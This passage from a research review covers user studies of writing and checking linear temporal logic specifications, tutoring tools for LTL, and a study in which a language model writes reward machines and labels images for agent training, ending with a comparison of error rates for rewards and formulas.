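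Participants leaned towards answering "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and not consider the others. This is a serious problem for safety checks, which are meant to find bad plans.

Unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain people's mistakes. Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were just as confident when wrong as when right.

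The study fairly tests the claim that people can check a system by reading its temporal specification. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone other than its authors. However, no participant judged a reward function, so the result doesn't show that formulas are harder to check than rewards. Software could also check every plan on such a small grid, although somebody would first have to define winning correctly.

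In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Siu and co-authors (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method in which people work through material themselves. Accuracy across three groups averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. One group had no active learning, so the teaching method may not explain the improvement over the earlier 45%.

### Teaching people, or asking them for less

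Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) turned the list of common mistakes into a free online tutor, described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*. One type of question gives an English sentence and several formulas to choose from. For "whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later", the correct choice is G (engine → F headlight). The wrong choices include engine → F headlight, for people who forget G, and G (engine → headlight), for people who forget F.

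The tutor explains each mistake with an example trajectory. It also estimates which misconceptions the learner has and asks more questions about them. After five wrong answers, it explains the most likely misconception in general terms.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. Mistakes about G were again the most common, at 29% of the wrong answers. Choosing a formula from a list is easier than writing one, so this error rate isn't comparable with those above. Some errors may also come from the tutor's automatically generated English. Prasad and colleagues give the example "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". The figures don't show whether people write better formulas after using the tutor.

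*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which people with almost no knowledge of LTL narrowed down a set of candidate formulas by saying which trajectories were acceptable, instead of writing a formula themselves. The median number of trajectories they had to classify was between 8 and 13. The approach relies on judging single trajectories, which was what participants in the earlier studies did best. But it can find the right formula only if that formula is among the candidates.

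### Language models as authors

In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward machines from English instructions. They used Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, on 12 tasks set in a grid world, a simulated robot workspace and a 3D room. In one task, the agent has to visit a red object, a blue object and a green object in that order while avoiding triangles.

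The model listed the propositions that the tasks in each environment needed, then wrote a machine for each task. Where a task had independent parts, such as opening a drawer and opening a window, the model wrote a small machine for each part and software combined them. Parac and colleagues repeated this ten times per task and compared the results with machines written by experts. They counted two machines as equivalent if the same shortest sequences of events, up to 15 steps long, completed the task in both. For the one task that repeats forever, they compared a single lap.

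| Propositions | Form of the answer | Equivalent to the expert's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | One machine for each independent part | 120 of 120 |
| Written by the model | One machine for each independent part | 114 of 120 |
| Written by experts | A single machine for the whole task | 87 of 120 |

Most failures with a single machine came from three robot tasks whose parts the agent could complete in more than one order. A single machine needs a path for every permitted order, so the model had more transitions to get right.

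The six failures in the middle row were malformed machines, such as ones with two possible next states for the same event. Software can detect such errors and prompt the model to try again. The mistakes people made in the LTL studies are harder to catch, because most of their formulas were valid LTL with the wrong meaning.

This is a good result for a model that was not among the strongest available at the time, but the test was fairly easy. The instructions explicitly stated the order of events and the things to avoid, so the result doesn't show how the model handles instructions that are vague or omit something the designer wants. The middle row also depends partly on the model's judgement, because its propositions sometimes differed from the experts' and Parac and colleagues had the same model translate between them before comparing the machines.

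### From written machines to trained agents

Parac and colleagues also used Gemma, instead of a hand-written labelling function, to decide from images which propositions were true. They then trained agents with machines and propositions written by experts, so the results show how well Gemma labels images but not how well agents learn from the machines it writes.

They compared this method with asking the model to judge progress or success on the whole instruction from images:

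| Task | Reward machine with image labels | Model estimates progress | Model judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 100% | 31% | 14% |
| Close a drawer and a window, then lock both | 53% | 10% | 9% |
| Pick up a ball, a box and another ball in order | 93% | 38% | 44% |

The reward machine did best on all 12 tasks, partly because the experts had already broken each task into steps. Labelling errors lowered its performance on the drawer and window task, where the model recognised a fully open window in only 40% of the images that showed one. With correct labels, agents succeeded 97% of the time.

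A smaller test shows why judging the whole task from images is difficult. The agent had to reach a triangle and then a circle, and the model had to estimate the agent's progress from images in shuffled order. An image of the grid doesn't show whether the agent has already visited the triangle. The correlation between the model's estimates and the true order of the images was 0.54. The researchers then supplied the missing information in two ways. Colouring visited objects yellow raised the correlation to 0.88, and splitting each trajectory where the agent reached the triangle raised it to 0.99.

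Language models can also write rewards as program code. Eureka and Text2Reward (both 2024) generate reward functions over the environment's state, and ARM-FM (2025) generates reward machines along with code for their propositions. Parac and colleagues cite all three systems but did not test their own method against any of them. Generated code that uses only the current state has the same limits as any other Markov reward, no matter how capable the model that writes it is.

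### Are formulas easier to write than rewards?

None of these studies gave the same task to people writing rewards and to people writing formulas. The claim that formulas are easier to write therefore remains untested by them. Their error rates look comparable, but they measure different things:

| Study | Who wrote the specification | What they wrote | What counted as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
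| Booth and colleagues | 30 people trained in reinforcement learning | One reward each | The best policy failed the task in at least one layout | 53% of people |
| Greenman and colleagues, 2022 | Students and researchers | Several short LTL formulas each | The formula had a different meaning from the intended one | 28% to 47% of answers |
| Greenman and colleagues, 2024 | Students and symposium attendees | Several short formulas each | The same | 21% to 66% of answers |
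| Parac and colleagues | A language model | Reward machines for 12 tasks | The machine was malformed or not equivalent to an expert's | 5% of runs, with its own propositions |

Participants in the reward study had up to an hour for one answer and could watch trained agents before submitting it. Participants in the formula studies answered several questions and, at most, had software check their syntax. A reward also counted as correct if the best policy under it was the right one, even if it ranked other policies badly, while a formula had to be right about every possible trajectory.

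Each study also used tasks that suited the kind of specification it tested. Minimizing the number of hungry steps is a natural goal for a reward, but a plain LTL formula can't express it. An agent that eats only once every thousand steps would still satisfy G F ¬hungry. The condition "red is on at exactly one step" takes one line of LTL, but a reward for it needs memory of earlier steps.

A fairer comparison would use a task that both rewards and formulas can express, such as reaching a goal without touching lava. Half of the participants could write a reward and half a formula, with the same time and the same chance to watch trained agents. Researchers could then compute the best policy under each specification and count how often it touches the lava or fails to reach the goal.
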